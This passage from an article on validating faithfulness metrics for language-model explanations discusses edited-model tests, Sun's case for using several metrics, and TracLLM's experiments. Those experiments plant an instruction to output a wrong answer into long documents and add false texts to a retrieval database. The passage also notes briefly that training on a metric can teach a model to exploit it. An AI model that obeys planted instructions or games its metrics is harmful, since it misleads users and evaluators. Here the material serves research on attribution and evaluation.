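Two metrics are missing from the table because they scored almost zero. One measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. The other inserts a random word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Both can take only a few values, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The near-zero scores therefore mean that these metrics rarely distinguish the two explanations, not that they rate the unfaithful one higher.

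This also affects the conclusion that continuous metrics are better than yes/no ones. With Qwen on fact checking, the version of the ellipsis metric that only records whether the answer changes scored 0.008, compared with 0.824 for the continuous version. Ties probably explain much of this difference. Giving half a point for each tie would distinguish a metric that produces tied scores from one that produces wrong rankings.

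A more serious problem with the analogy results is that the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how surprising each explanation was to the edited model. The explanation that matched the edit should be less surprising. It almost always was on fact checking, but on analogies it was less surprising in fewer than half of the pairs. So neither CC-SHAP's 0.939 nor its 0.318 is strong evidence of how well the metric works.

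In the main experiment, the edits were statements in the prompt, and the researchers wrote the explanations to match them. The metrics may behave differently when the changed fact is in the model's parameters. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks on Qwen with a method that changes the parameters. The ellipsis metric's score on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for cutting the explanation short fell from 0.752 to 0.484.

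They nevertheless report strong agreement between the two kinds of edit, with a correlation of 0.91 across metrics on fact checking. Recalculating it from their published scores shows that this result depends on two metrics that score near zero with both kinds of edit. Without those two, the correlation is about −0.37. That figure rests on only six scores, but it does not support the claim that the choice of editing method hardly matters.

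The answer in all four tasks is a word, a number or a choice between options, and the explanations Zaman and Srivastava wrote are mostly about a sentence long. They didn't test similarity fidelity or any other metric that compares long responses, so their results don't show that those metrics fail. The results do show that researchers can use a metric for years without knowing whether it detects faithful explanations.

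### Planting the cause in the prompt

Another way to know what caused an output is to plant the cause in the input. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that search a long document for the passages that caused an output. It inserts an instruction such as "When the query is [query], output [incorrect answer]" into the document five times at random positions. If the model then gives the incorrect answer, the inserted text almost certainly caused it, and a good attribution method should rank the passages containing that text highest.

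The documents average between about 10,600 and 18,400 words, depending on the dataset, and Wang and colleagues divide them into passages of 100 words. In a second experiment, they add five false texts to a database, and a search system retrieves 50 texts from it for each question. TracLLM divides the passages into groups, keeps the groups with the highest scores and splits those further. The table gives each method's precision, the share of the passages it selected that contained planted text. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

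| Method | Instructions in long stories | False texts among search results |
|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| The model's own citations | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gradients | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the instruction appeared five times, and the four remaining copies still produced the wrong answer. In MExGen's tests, the same method was close behind the best ones, with an area of 13.1 on DistilBART's news summaries compared with 13.8 for L-SHAP. The method's rank depends on how much of the important information the document repeats.

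Giving the model one passage at a time worked well because each copy was enough by itself. Wang and colleagues describe a case where this would fail. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither passage alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie.

These experiments test attribution methods, but evaluators could use the same cases to test faithfulness metrics. An explanation that names one of the five copies is correct, but, as with "superb" in the film review, it would do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. If the evaluator had instead split the cause between two passages, an explanation that named one of them would do badly on sufficiency and well on comprehensiveness. A validation set should include both duplicated and split causes, because a metric that passes on one may fail on the other.

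#### From a planted answer to a planted paragraph

TracLLM's experiments show that known causes can be used to test a metric on very long inputs. They don't show the same for long outputs, because an attack counts as successful if a short incorrect answer appears somewhere in the response. An inserted command also influences the response much more strongly than most sentences in an ordinary prompt, so a metric could detect the command and still miss a note that only changed the emphasis of a paragraph.

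An evaluator could adapt the method to longer responses. Suppose a prompt contains ten notes about a hotel, and the evaluator adds a note that the pool is closed until June. The model writes a paragraph that recommends the hotel and mentions the closure. For the sentence about the pool, an attribution that ranks the added note first is better than one that ranks a note about breakfast first. The evaluator can check how often a metric gives the better attribution a higher score and report this share as diagnosticity is reported. With 200 such prompts, random scoring would usually give a share between 0.43 and 0.57.

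For the whole paragraph, the right answer is no longer clear, because the added note caused one sentence and the hotel's name and location may have influenced the others more. The evaluator could plant something that changes the entire response, such as an instruction to write a complaint instead of a recommendation, but almost any metric would detect its effect. Planted causes can therefore validate a metric more easily for particular claims within a long response than for the response as a whole.

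The evaluator should also generate the response without the added note, in case the model mentions the closure anyway.

### Why no metric is generally accepted

Evaluators lack a ground truth for ordinary responses. Sun's review of the field notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each metric measures a proxy and depends on its own assumptions. Recent attempts to build a ground truth use explanations labelled by experts, or tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have taken, but Sun points out that these remain tied to particular tasks. The same is true of edited models and planted passages. Even if a metric detects an inserted command, evaluators still have to assume that it works on prompts where nobody knows what caused the response.

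Even with a perfect record of the model's computation, evaluators would still have to decide when two responses count as the same. They disagree about this, and their decision affects what the explanation has to explain. If a deletion changes the wording of a response but preserves its claims, the deleted text matters under a log-probability score but not under an entailment score. Both results can be right, since the first score measures the effect on word choice and the second measures the effect on claims.

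Access to the model further limits the choice of metric. Log-probability did best in the cross-evaluation, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues couldn't use it for every model in their study because they ran Llama-3-8B through a service that returned only text, although anyone can download this model and read its probabilities. They therefore used the summarisation score for Llama and log-probability for DistilBART. Using only log-probability across the field would exclude many commercial models, but using only text comparisons would mean ignoring better information where it is available.

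Published numbers are hard to combine. On the same news data, C-LIME's area was 13.6 for DistilBART and 22.4 for Llama-3, but the units differ, so these figures don't show that C-LIME explains Llama better. Even if both models were measured with the same score, they would differ in the best and worst values they allow, which is why Edin and colleagues normalise the curves. Cosine similarity also depends on the encoder, which has its own scale and floor for unrelated texts.

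Small changes to an experiment can also reverse a close result. In the 2024 preprint, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report an area of 31.7 for C-LIME and 30.7 for PartitionSHAP with Flan-UL2 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the conference version, PartitionSHAP is ahead, 33.2 to 32.1, with the same model, dataset and score.

#### Different metrics for different purposes

Sun argues that no single faithfulness metric is sufficient for every task and application. To support this, Sun trained models to score better on one metric of the reasoning they write before answering, then checked whether their scores on other metrics rose too. Some metrics work by altering the written reasoning, and gains on one of these didn't consistently carry over to the others. Sun concludes that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that evaluators should report several together.

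There is a good case for this view, because people use explanations for different purposes and one score can't serve them all well. A hospital checking why a model recommended a dose needs to know what changed the dose, and can ignore the wording. A developer who wants to know why a model keeps using one stock phrase needs to know what leads to that wording. An investigator looking for a planted instruction needs to find the passage that can produce the output on its own, even if the output would stay the same without it because other copies of the instruction are present.

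But Sun's experiment doesn't fully establish the stronger claim that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness. Training a model to improve a score can teach it to exploit the score's weaknesses, and those gains wouldn't carry over to other metrics either. A metric that measured mostly noise would also show no consistent relation to the others. Tests against known causes could help tell these cases apart, because a metric that captures a real aspect of faithfulness should at least give different scores to explanations that differ in that aspect.

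In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness metrics to select self-explanations as examples for a model's prompt. The metrics disagreed substantially and selected different explanations, so the choice of metric affected the model's performance on the task. Selecting the explanations that scored as most faithful improved performance only slightly on average.

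Accepting several metrics also gives researchers more freedom to report whichever one favours their method. They can limit this by naming the purpose and the metric before running the experiment, and by validating the metric on cases that fit the purpose. For the hospital, they would plant a patient detail that changes the dose and check whether the metric scores an explanation that names this detail higher than one that names something else.
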